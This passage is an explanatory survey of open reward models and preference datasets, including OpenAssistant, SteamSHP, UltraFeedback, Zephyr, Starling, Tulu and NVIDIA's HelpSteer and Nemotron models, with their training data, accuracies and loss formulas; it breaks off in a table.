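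The small models are built on ELECTRA and DeBERTa, which are encoders. An encoder represents each word using the text both before and after it. This suits it to classification, but it can't write answers the way a chat model does. Meta started Llama 2's reward model and policy from the same weights, but a laboratory can't do that with an encoder.

*Reward model trained from human feedback*, OpenAssistant's model card for the first encoders, says they were trained on three outside datasets. Two were from OpenAI, the summary comparisons and comparisons of long answers from WebGPT, a model that could search the web. The third was a synthetic set of paired answers to instructions. OpenAssistant added Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons for the second version of the large DeBERTa model, *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023).

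The larger models use Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model* lists its training data as the volunteers' data in English, Spanish, German and French, mixed with five other datasets. The base model was a Pythia checkpoint that, judging by its name, had already been trained on GPT4All, a collection of assistant answers generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

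| Reward model | Volunteers' rankings? | Other training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | No | WebGPT, summaries, synthetic pairs | Apache 2.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | No | WebGPT, summaries, synthetic pairs | MIT |
| DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | No | The same three, plus HH-RLHF | MIT |
| Pythia 6.9B | Yes, in four languages | WebGPT, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), half of HellaSwag, a tenth each of HH-RLHF and the summaries | Apache 2.0 |

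HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a passage, so it adds pairs about common sense rather than preference. SHP contains 385,000 preferences derived from Reddit votes, more than twice the number of messages in the OpenAssistant dataset. Unless the training code used only part of SHP, the Pythia model may have learned at least as much from Reddit as from the volunteers. The WebGPT, summary and Anthropic data include text written by language models, which should offset some of the weakness of human-written replies.

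OpenAssistant also released *oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5* (2023), a smaller Pythia reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. Kilcher and colleagues say they trained their Pythia reward models on OpenAssistant data.

The card for the second DeBERTa model, also titled *Reward model trained from human feedback*, gives accuracies on held-out pairs:

| Reward model | WebGPT | Summaries | Synthetic pairs | HH-RLHF |
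|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 59.3% | 68.7% | 99.9% | 54.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 61.1% | 72.2% | 99.9% | 55.6% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | 61.6% | 71.5% | 99.9% | 69.3% |

OpenAssistant suspected that the models scored almost perfectly on the synthetic pairs because some surface pattern revealed the better answer. If so, these pairs taught the models little about quality. The last column shows how poorly preferences carried over between tasks. The first large DeBERTa model, trained to judge summaries and web answers, did only slightly better than guessing on Anthropic's conversations. Training on those conversations raised that score by almost 14 points and barely changed the other results.

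### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

The project first used its reward models to compare supervised models. Its training team had found by reading samples that next-token accuracy was a poor guide to answer quality. *Report (draft)*, the team's working notes from April 2023, describes scoring samples with two Pythia reward models instead. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with each other, but the 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores had a correlation of −0.50 with next-token accuracy, so the supervised models that best predicted the reference text tended to get lower rewards. OpenAI had seen something similar with InstructGPT, and human ratings supported this. OpenAssistant's evidence is weaker because its two reward models came from the same family and could easily share a bias.

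According to the notes, the choice of pretrained model affected a reward model's accuracy more than settings such as the learning rate did. The team chose Pythia for RLHF as a compromise between accuracy and speed.

For PPO, the project started from a supervised model, had it respond to unanswered questions, and used the reward model's score minus a KL penalty as the reward. According to the April notes, RLHF took 82 hours of training, compared with 1,602 for supervised models and 321 for reward models.

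In an early version of their paper, Kilcher and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Leaving out ties, people preferred the Pythia model's answer in 48.3% of 5,889 comparisons. RLHF training of the project's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA models was still under way, and the researchers expected it to bring significant improvements. The near tie is therefore evidence that the volunteers wrote useful demonstrations, but it has no bearing on whether their rankings made a good reward.

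### SteamSHP and Reddit votes

Stanford NLP released the other early open reward model, *SteamSHP-flan-t5-large* (2023), in February of that year under the Apache 2.0 licence. Its main training dataset, SHP, takes preferences from upvotes and downvotes on replies in 18 Reddit communities, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Stanford NLP also trained the model on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. Anthropic had also used Reddit votes, but only for preference model pretraining.

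SteamSHP takes a question with two answers and predicts which answer people will find more helpful. It is a fine-tuned version of Google's language model FLAN-T5 and comes in two sizes, with 780 million and 3 billion parameters. According to the model card for the larger one, *SteamSHP-XL*, the smaller one is on average only 0.75 points less accurate. Votes on comments are plentiful and reflect many readers' opinions, but readers may vote for a joke as well as a correct answer, and the comments are written by people rather than generated by a policy. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, SteamSHP-XL and an OpenAssistant model both had accuracy close to chance.

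### Later uses

Free weights let other groups put the OpenAssistant models to work in their own experiments. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, used the Pythia 6.9B model to make preference pairs for DPO. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 9,000 of the best OpenAssistant conversations, then sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. The researchers kept a pair if

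$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores, $\tau$ is a scaling constant and $\eta$ the threshold. With $\tau = 1$, the left side is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people prefer answer $i$. A threshold of 0.85 would then keep only pairs whose scores differ by more than 1.73.

With GPT-4 as the judge, this method did better than PPO, rejection sampling, DPO on the original labels, and DPO on each prompt's best and worst answers. It also worked with a second reward model trained only on WebGPT comparisons. A threshold makes sense with an imperfect reward model because it drops pairs with close scores, where random errors are most common. It can't remove a consistent bias, which may produce large score gaps in favor of the worse answer.

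Researchers can also compare the two large DeBERTa models to get an idea of what HH-RLHF teaches, since the models differ mainly in whether they trained on it. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used both models to score all 160,800 pairs in their copy of the dataset. The earlier model scored the human-chosen reply higher on 57% of pairs, and the later one did so on 74%. On 8% of pairs, only the earlier model matched the human choice. The 74% probably overstates the later model's accuracy on new pairs, since it had trained on this dataset, and OpenAssistant's own figure for held-out pairs is 69%.

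To find out what the models rewarded, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, then fitted a regression to the scores. In the earlier model, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with otherwise identical features. In the later model, it scored 2.09 points higher, which predicts that people would prefer it 89% of the time. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Training on HH-RLHF evidently taught the later model much of what Anthropic had intended.

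Some of the remaining disagreement may be due to the labels. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got right, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Mislabelled or ambiguous pairs would explain this gap, though language models can also share a mistaken idea of what is helpful. The later model also often disagreed more with people when replies were rewritten in a more positive tone.

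In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant in place of human judges. They wanted to forecast how much people would gain from light optimization against an imperfect score. Their formula for the gain is $A\sqrt{d} + Bd$, where $d$ is the KL divergence from the starting point. $A$ measures how well the score tracks human ratings, and a negative $B$ means that the gain starts to level off. Most of their tests reweighted texts that people had already rated.

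In a test with real training, Choi and colleagues used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on preference pairs chosen by a reward model from the Chinese company Skywork. They measured the improvement with the DeBERTa model, which had no part in the training. The policy gained about 0.021 points on DeBERTa's scale, half of the 0.042 available from reweighting the same candidate answers by their Skywork scores at the same KL divergence. A higher DeBERTa score doesn't necessarily mean a better answer, and Choi and colleagues caution that this was not a human evaluation.

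The second DeBERTa model averages only 32.0% on RewardBench 2, according to the model card *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*. Guessing gives 25% in most categories of this newer benchmark. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues named Open Assistant's volunteer data among the datasets that needed updating to remain effective for reward models as language models improved. By then, many open developers had switched from volunteers to ratings from GPT-4.

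## UltraFeedback and the reward models trained on GPT-4's ratings

UltraFeedback is a dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers that GPT-4 rated and critiqued. UltraRM is a reward model trained on that dataset. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), mainly at Tsinghua University, introduced both in *UltraFeedback*. Anthropic had already used AI labels for harmlessness in Constitutional AI, but UltraFeedback used GPT-4 to judge the general quality of answers. The dataset became more influential than the reward model, because developers could use DPO to train policies on pairs of its answers without a reward model.

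### From prompts to ratings

Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 21,000 came from FLAN, a collection of language tasks, and 20,000 from ShareGPT, which contains users' conversations with ChatGPT. Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, two sets of model-written instructions, supplied about 10,000 each. The rest came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and FalseQA, whose questions rest on false premises.

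For each prompt, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. Some models came in several sizes, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Models from one family write in a similar style, but the larger ones usually give better answers, so a reward model can't identify the better answer from style alone. To vary the answers further, the researchers gave each model an extra instruction, such as to admit uncertainty or to state its confidence as a percentage.

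GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (whether an answer expresses the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness. It saw all four answers together, with a description of what each score meant, and gave a reason for each rating. In a separate request for each answer, GPT-4 wrote a critique with suggestions for improvement and an overall score from 1 to 10. Every answer has two quality scores, the average of its four aspect ratings and the overall score from its critique, and the highest-scoring answer often differs between the two.

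### One prompt and its pairs

One ShareGPT user had asked for the best time to take vitamin D supplements. GPT-4 rated the four answers for instruction-following as follows:

| Model | Answer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 40B Instruct | Two sentences recommending the morning or afternoon | 3 |
| GPT-4 | Two short paragraphs recommending a meal with healthy fats | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | A greeting, four numbered guidelines and several reminders | 5 |
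| UltraLM 13B | Three paragraphs, which also raise the option of large weekly doses | 5 |

GPT-4 marked down its own answer because it could have given more detail, and gave full marks to the two longest.

Suppose the other three aspects received the same ratings, so the averages are 3, 4, 5 and 5. Four answers make six pairs, but the answers from Llama and UltraLM tie, which leaves five usable pairs. Llama's and UltraLM's answers each beat GPT-4's and Falcon's, and GPT-4's beats Falcon's. The full dataset yields 340,025 pairs out of about 384,000 possible, and ties probably account for most of the difference.

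### UltraRM

UltraRM starts from Llama 2 13B. Cui and colleagues trained it for one epoch with the margin loss Meta used for Llama 2. They set the margin to the gap between the two answers' ratings, rescaled to be at most 1.

More than half of UltraRM's training data came from human preferences. The researchers combined the 340,025 UltraFeedback pairs with 198,556 from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), 118,263 from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 92,858 from OpenAI's summary comparisons, for a total of 749,702. They also trained two variants, one on UltraFeedback alone and one on the full mixture with the overall critique scores in place of the average ratings.

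The table gives accuracy on human preferences, with Meta's own figures for its Llama 2 reward model:

| Reward model | HH-RLHF (helpfulness) | WebGPT | Summaries | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 55.4% | 62.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | 67.6% | – | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| UltraRM, UltraFeedback only | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% |
| UltraRM, overall scores | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% |
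| UltraRM | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| Llama 2 helpfulness, 70B | 72.0% | – | 75.5% | 80.0% |

The UltraFeedback-only model is the best evidence that GPT-4's ratings predict human choices, because it was trained without human preferences. Adding human data helped on the three test sets from the same sources as that data, but made almost no difference on WebGPT, which none of the UltraRM models was trained on.

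The overall scores did worse on WebGPT. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating separate aspects is more precise, or that GPT-4 applied a more consistent standard when given all four answers together. They also found that SteamSHP, which takes two answers as input, is biased towards whichever comes first. On SHP, it chose the preferred reply 71.8% of the time when that reply came first and only 31.4% when it came second. Meta's higher figure for SteamSHP on this data, 75.7%, may therefore depend on the order in which Meta presented the replies.

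The team released the dataset, UltraRM and UltraCM, a second model that writes critiques instead of giving scores.

### UltraRM in best-of-n sampling and PPO

Cui and colleagues used UltraRM to pick the best of several answers from UltraLM 13B, a chat model built on the original LLaMA. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, UltraLM won 76.5% of the time with a single sample, 84.6% with the better of two, and 91.5% with the best of 16.

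PPO training of UltraLM ran for 80 iterations of 512 samples each, using UltraFeedback's prompts. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 80.7% to 86.3%. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 39.9% to 57.8% on the Evol-Instruct test set and from 38.2% to 64.9% on the UltraChat test set. PPO mostly changed how the model answered, since scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose by only about a point.

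GPT-4 judged all these comparisons, and its ratings had also trained the reward model, so a policy could have done well merely by learning GPT-4's preferences. The researchers therefore had three students judge a sample of the answers, and kept the 266 comparisons on which a majority agreed. On average, the trained policy beat GPT-3.5 Turbo 64.3% of the time according to the students and 67.3% according to GPT-4. These averages are close only because large differences on individual datasets cancel out. The students gave the policy a lower win rate than GPT-4 did on UltraChat (46.3% against 61.0%) and a higher one on Evol-Instruct (68.1% against 57.1%). They preferred the policy to GPT-3.5 Turbo on both sets, but GPT-4's win rates are a poor guide to how strong that preference was.

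### Zephyr and the spread of DPO

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes UltraFeedback as the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the "DPO revolution". Zephyr 7B, from a team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did the most to popularise using UltraFeedback with DPO. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then trained it on UltraFeedback with DPO.

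DPO works without a reward model because the policy's own probabilities can serve as scores. For any reward $r$ and KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, the policy $\pi^*$ that earns the most reward after the penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, and putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

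$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Zephyr used $\beta = 0.1$. If training makes the policy 22,000 times likelier to write the chosen answer and no likelier to write the rejected one, the difference is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the loss is 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores the chosen answer one point higher.

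Tunstall and colleagues made one pair from each prompt. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, because always using the worst answer would have given less variety and easier comparisons. In the vitamin D example, Llama's answer might be paired with Falcon's, GPT-4's or even UltraLM's, which had the same rating. The resulting binarized dataset has one chosen and one rejected answer for each prompt and leaves out the ratings.

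Training Zephyr took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, while Llama 2-Chat 70B scored 6.86. Llama was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, with 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. Zephyr used no human comparisons, whereas Meta had paid for more than a million. Zephyr was much weaker at mathematics and coding than the leading commercial models. Tunstall and colleagues trained it only for helpfulness and did not address safety.

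### Wrong scores and test questions

Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the binarized data by score and noticed that some chosen answers had the top overall score, 10, but scathing critiques. It narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples and reported the bug. Tunstall and colleagues say they chose answers by their mean score, but according to Argilla, Zephyr's data used the overall scores from the critiques. Argilla is probably right about the released data, since it found the same errors there.

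Argilla then made new pairs from the average of the four aspect ratings, which changed the chosen answer for about half the prompts. The 2,000 faulty examples could explain only a small part of that, so GPT-4's two ways of scoring must often have led to different choices. Yet when Argilla used Zephyr's recipe to train a model, Notus, on the new pairs, it performed almost the same as Zephyr. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench and 91.4% on AlpacaEval, where its gain over Zephyr was smaller than the margin of error. Many of the changed choices were probably between answers of similar quality.

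UltraFeedback also contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a test on a popular leaderboard for open models. Nathan Lambert warned in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* that this probably gave Zephyr an unrealistic boost. Cui and colleagues had included the prompts on purpose, and had checked for overlap only with the three test sets they used to compare chat models. The forum post *TruthfulQA contamination*, by the user YodelJudo, lists cleaned versions from Argilla and the Allen Institute for AI.

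The Allen Institute's later experiments suggest that contamination explains little of the dataset's effect on truthfulness. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts, and its TruthfulQA score still rose from 56.6 to 69.3. Training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone lowered the score slightly, to 55.7, though a set that small might have little effect whatever prompts it contained.

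### Starling's reward models

The Starling reward models and policies were trained with GPT-4's rankings instead of its ratings. The rankings come from Nectar, a dataset from researchers at Berkeley. The larger reward model starts from Yi-34B-Chat, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI (Zhu, Frick and colleagues, *Starling-RM-34B*).

Zhu and colleagues trained on each ranking as a whole, with a method that extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two answers. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the judge picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. For $K$ answers with scores $r_1$ to $r_K$, listed from best to worst, the loss is

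$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model gives the top answer a 67% chance of coming first, and the middle answer then has a 73% chance of beating the last. The whole ranking has a probability of 49% and a loss of 0.72. With two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss. InstructGPT's method also used whole rankings, but averaged the loss over separate pairs of answers.

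| Reward model | Chatbot Arena users' choices | True over false answers | Safe over unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | 76.2% | 68.4% | 76.7% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.7% | 71.2% | 78.2% |

The larger reward model was more accurate on all three tests. Nexusflow, which released it, reports that the 7-billion-parameter policy trained against it with PPO scored 8.12 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.09 for the earlier Starling policy. The two policies differed in more than their reward models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the more accurate reward model.

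### Better reward models, similar policies

Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, the Allen Institute's fine-tuned version of Llama 2, on each of 14 preference datasets and compared the results on 11 benchmarks. UltraFeedback gave the highest average score, 61.0, followed by Nectar (59.2) and HH-RLHF (58.1). The starting model scored 56.8. The averages include AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge and so may favour datasets labelled by GPT-4.

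Using the aspect ratings gave a result 0.7 points higher than using the overall scores. The quality of the answers made surprisingly little difference. Training on 10,000 examples with answers from the pool's strongest models gave an average of 57.3, and training on the same number from its weakest models gave 57.5. The policy's learning seems to have depended more on which answers GPT-4 chose than on how good the answers were.

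The researchers then compared DPO with PPO on five datasets. For PPO, they trained a reward model on the same pairs that DPO used directly. PPO did better on all five, by 0.7 points on average. It scored higher than DPO in coding, safety and reasoning but lower in truthfulness, and it needed considerably more computation.

Finally, they varied the reward model. They trained scorers with 13 and 70 billion parameters, each on either the 60,908 UltraFeedback pairs or a mixture of about 260,000 pairs that added HelpSteer, Nectar, Stack Exchange, HH-RLHF and a set of mathematics solutions. All four then trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy:

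| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Grade-school maths after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly. The 13B reward model trained on the mixture scored almost 19 points higher on it than the 13B model trained on UltraFeedback, but PPO produced a slightly worse policy with it. PPO worked best with the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone. It raised the starting model's average by 6.0 points, only 0.6 more than with the 13B UltraFeedback model, and most of that difference came from mathematics.

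A larger reward model helped more when the training prompts resembled the test. With prompts from the mathematics benchmark's training set, the best policy solved 62% of the test problems, up from 46% before PPO. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix did not improve overall performance. These results come from one family of policies, but they suggest that a developer with limited compute loses little by using a small reward model, unless it cares mainly about mathematics.

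### Tulu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute built on the UltraFeedback method for Tulu 3, the open training recipe it published in November 2024. It kept the four aspects and the 1-to-5 scale, but updated the pool with newer models and used GPT-4o as the judge. It also added answers from the Tulu 3 model. UltraFeedback's answers all came from other models, but Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy learns best from comparisons of text like its own. Tulu 3 used the pairs for DPO, then continued with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check the answer.

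Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, compared UltraFeedback with Tulu 3's preference data by running DPO on two models under identical training settings. UltraFeedback raised the average score over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 51.4 for a Llama model and from 56.6 to 58.4 for a Qwen model. Tulu 3's data raised the averages to 54.0 and 59.6. Both models had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on Tulu data, which may have favoured Tulu 3's pairs.

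Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with an independent reward model. Its scores matched only 70–80% of the choices in each dataset, so using a newer judge had evidently not removed the doubtful pairs. They then selected the best examples from five datasets, including UltraFeedback, and the resulting mixture outperformed Tulu 3's data on key benchmarks with 30% fewer pairs.

For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the institute largely stopped using a judge and instead assumed that a larger model's answer is nearly always better than a smaller one's. It took the chosen answers from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. These pairs are very cheap to produce, but a policy trained on them can learn whatever habits distinguish the larger model from the smaller one, whether or not they make an answer better. Cui and colleagues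 had tried to avoid this risk by mixing models. For its chat version without long reasoning, the institute also used pairs judged by a GPT model.

### The arguments over GPT-4 as a labeller

The main attraction of AI ratings is that a research group can collect them much faster than human ratings and without hiring anyone. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over roughly six weeks, and some of the data usually proves unusable. UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4's ratings, has almost three times as many pairs as the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. In a course lecture, Lambert says that earlier models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo were not reliable enough to supervise other models, and that this changed with GPT-4.

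GPT-4 also agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs as a win, tie or loss. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55–58% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority verdict in 68.6% of cases. The students may not represent users in general, but Starling-RM-34B's 80.7% accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes also suggests GPT-4's judgments are close to those of many users.

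GPT-4 can agree with human raters and still share their weaknesses, such as favoring long answers. Zhu and colleagues warn that their reward model probably favors longer responses and certain formats, as GPT-4 does, and Cui and colleagues list answer length, position and style as possible sources of bias. GPT-4 also makes mistakes on hard questions. When an expert worked out the correct answers to the reasoning tasks in Cui and colleagues' sample, the results closely matched the students' verdicts, while GPT-4 had scored the trained policy too low. With GPT-4 as the only judge, the same bias affects every label, whereas the biases of different crowdworkers partly average out.

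The legal objection to using GPT-4's ratings is that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to develop competing models. UltraFeedback has a permissive MIT licence, but that licence can't waive OpenAI's terms for anyone bound by them. Starling's developers released Starling-RM-34B under the Apache 2.0 licence on condition that nobody uses it to compete with OpenAI, though elsewhere on the model's page they limit it to non-commercial use. Such terms are a serious obstacle for companies, and NVIDIA returned to human ratings for its own data.

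Another way around the restriction is to keep the rating method but replace GPT-4 with another model. Argilla's *clean existing dataset*, a tutorial for its data software, uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for the UltraFeedback rating task. Meta's licence has its own conditions, and the labels would reflect Llama's preferences and errors instead of GPT-4's.

UltraFeedback is still widely used, according to *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study of what its binarized labels reward. On 500 random pairs, two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but a scorer trained to judge safety agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly less than chance. The labels therefore seem to favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety. The effect is small, and many of the prompts probably raise no safety question, since Cui and colleagues deliberately left out safety conversations.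 A developer who trains only on UltraFeedback would need another source of labels to teach a policy when to refuse.

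## NVIDIA's HelpSteer data and Nemotron reward models

NVIDIA has released human preference datasets called HelpSteer and reward models trained on them. The three datasets, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, all allow commercial use. NVIDIA's 2024 reward models, which output only a number, have been superseded. Since late 2025, the company has trained its Nemotron language models with generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a score.

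### Five ratings for every response

NVIDIA took most of the prompts for HelpSteer2, its 2024 dataset, from ShareGPT. It discarded ChatGPT's answers, which might have carried licensing restrictions, and had its own models write most of the new ones. For each prompt, annotators rated two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Only one person rated each response in the first HelpSteer dataset. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had at least three people rate each response, from a pool of about 1,000 US annotators hired through Scale AI. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response, and NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to each other. At least two people reviewed every annotation, and NVIDIA dropped annotators who often disagreed with the rest. It then removed about a tenth of the samples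 because their remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. These checks removed roughly half of all annotations and left 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each.

NVIDIA measured agreement between raters with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.71 after better guidance and quality control, and to 0.79 after the final filtering. It stayed much lower for verbosity (0.55) and for coherence and complexity (both 0.43).

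Part of this rise is automatic, because discarding the ratings that disagree most always raises agreement. The final figure therefore measures how consistent the released labels are, not how often people agree about answers. Some of the discarded disagreement was probably a matter of taste, as Zhang and colleagues found when they examined HelpSteer2's individual labels.

### Predicting ratings instead of choices

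Where a Bradley-Terry model gives each response one score, NVIDIA's regression model has five outputs, each trained to predict the annotators' rating of one attribute. To get a single reward, NVIDIA took a weighted sum, which it called goodness:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

Complexity and verbosity have a weight of zero. Suppose the model predicts these ratings for a short and a long answer to the same question:

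| Attribute | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Correctness | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Coherence | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Complexity | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Verbosity | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| **Goodness** | **6.51** | **6.72** |

The long answer scores 0.21 higher. If the developer gives verbosity a weight of −0.2, the short answer drops 0.2 points to 6.31 and the long one drops 0.6 to 6.12, so the short answer now scores higher. The developer can reverse the ranking with any weight below about −0.1, without retraining the model or collecting new labels.

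With a Bradley-Terry model, the developer would see only that the long answer scored slightly higher. The developer could subtract a penalty for length, but without knowing how much of the score was already a reward for length. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that has to predict verbosity separately is less likely to confuse it with quality. In their data, verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness. But correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so the five ratings contain much less than five independent pieces of information.

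NVIDIA chose the weights that best separated better from worse answers on RewardBench, so a RewardBench score calculated with them would somewhat overstate the model's quality.

### Nemotron-4-340B-Reward

NVIDIA trained two regression reward models on HelpSteer2, one from its own 340-billion-parameter base model and a smaller one from Meta's Llama 3 70B. In June 2024 the larger model led RewardBench with 92.0%, and the smaller one scored 88.8%. The same Llama base scored 79.1% when trained on OpenAssistant's data, 73.9% on HH-RLHF and 66.1% on the first HelpSteer. HelpSteer2 is smaller than any of these datasets, so the quality of the labels and responses evidently mattered more than their number.

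NVIDIA released the base and chat models alongside the reward model under a permissive licence, with training code and details of how it generated synthetic data, according to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). NVIDIA's researchers later recommended regression models for filtering fine-tuning data and cited Nemotron-4 for this use. Regression scores have a fixed scale, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3.

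Wang and colleagues used the smaller reward model to train Llama 3 70B in three ways. For DPO, they sampled ten answers per prompt and paired the one with the highest goodness with the one with the lowest. For PPO, goodness was the reward. The third method was NVIDIA's own SteerLM, in which the reward model labels each training example with its five ratings and the language model learns to write answers that match requested ratings. A user can then ask for, say, helpfulness 4 and verbosity 2. A revised version of SteerLM draws on Bayes' rule:

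$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer and $a$ the requested ratings. The reward model supplies the first factor on the right, the probability that the answer has those ratings, and an ordinary fine-tuned model supplies the second. If the fine-tuned model assigns two answers the same probability, but one is three times as likely to have the requested ratings, SteerLM should generate that answer three times as often as the other.

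The revised SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score the most, from 7.96 to 8.28, while PPO reached 8.13 and DPO 8.09. PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score from 60.3% to 56.3%, and DPO raised it to 63.3%. The choice of supervised data affected MT-Bench more than any of these methods did. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant conversations instead of NVIDIA's mostly synthetic set gave a score of only 6.75 before any use of the reward model.

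### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

These results did not show whether regression was better than Bradley-Terry training, because existing datasets had ratings or preferences but not both. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) compared the two methods. After rating the two responses in HelpSteer2, annotators had also said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better), and had written a short justification. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie.

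The preferences added information to the helpfulness ratings, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same rating. But agreement on the raw preferences was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.49. NVIDIA again kept the three closest judgements for each pair and removed pairs that had wide disagreement or averaged to a tie. This raised kappa to 0.88 and left 7,118 pairs.

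To use the strength of each preference, the researchers tried Meta's margin loss and a new "scaled" loss:

$$\text{loss} = -m \log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $m$ is 1, 2 or 3. A "much better" pair counts as much as three copies of a "slightly better" one. Suppose the chosen response in such a pair scores one point higher. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. Unlike a margin, scaling only makes the pair more important.

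All the models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Training method | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
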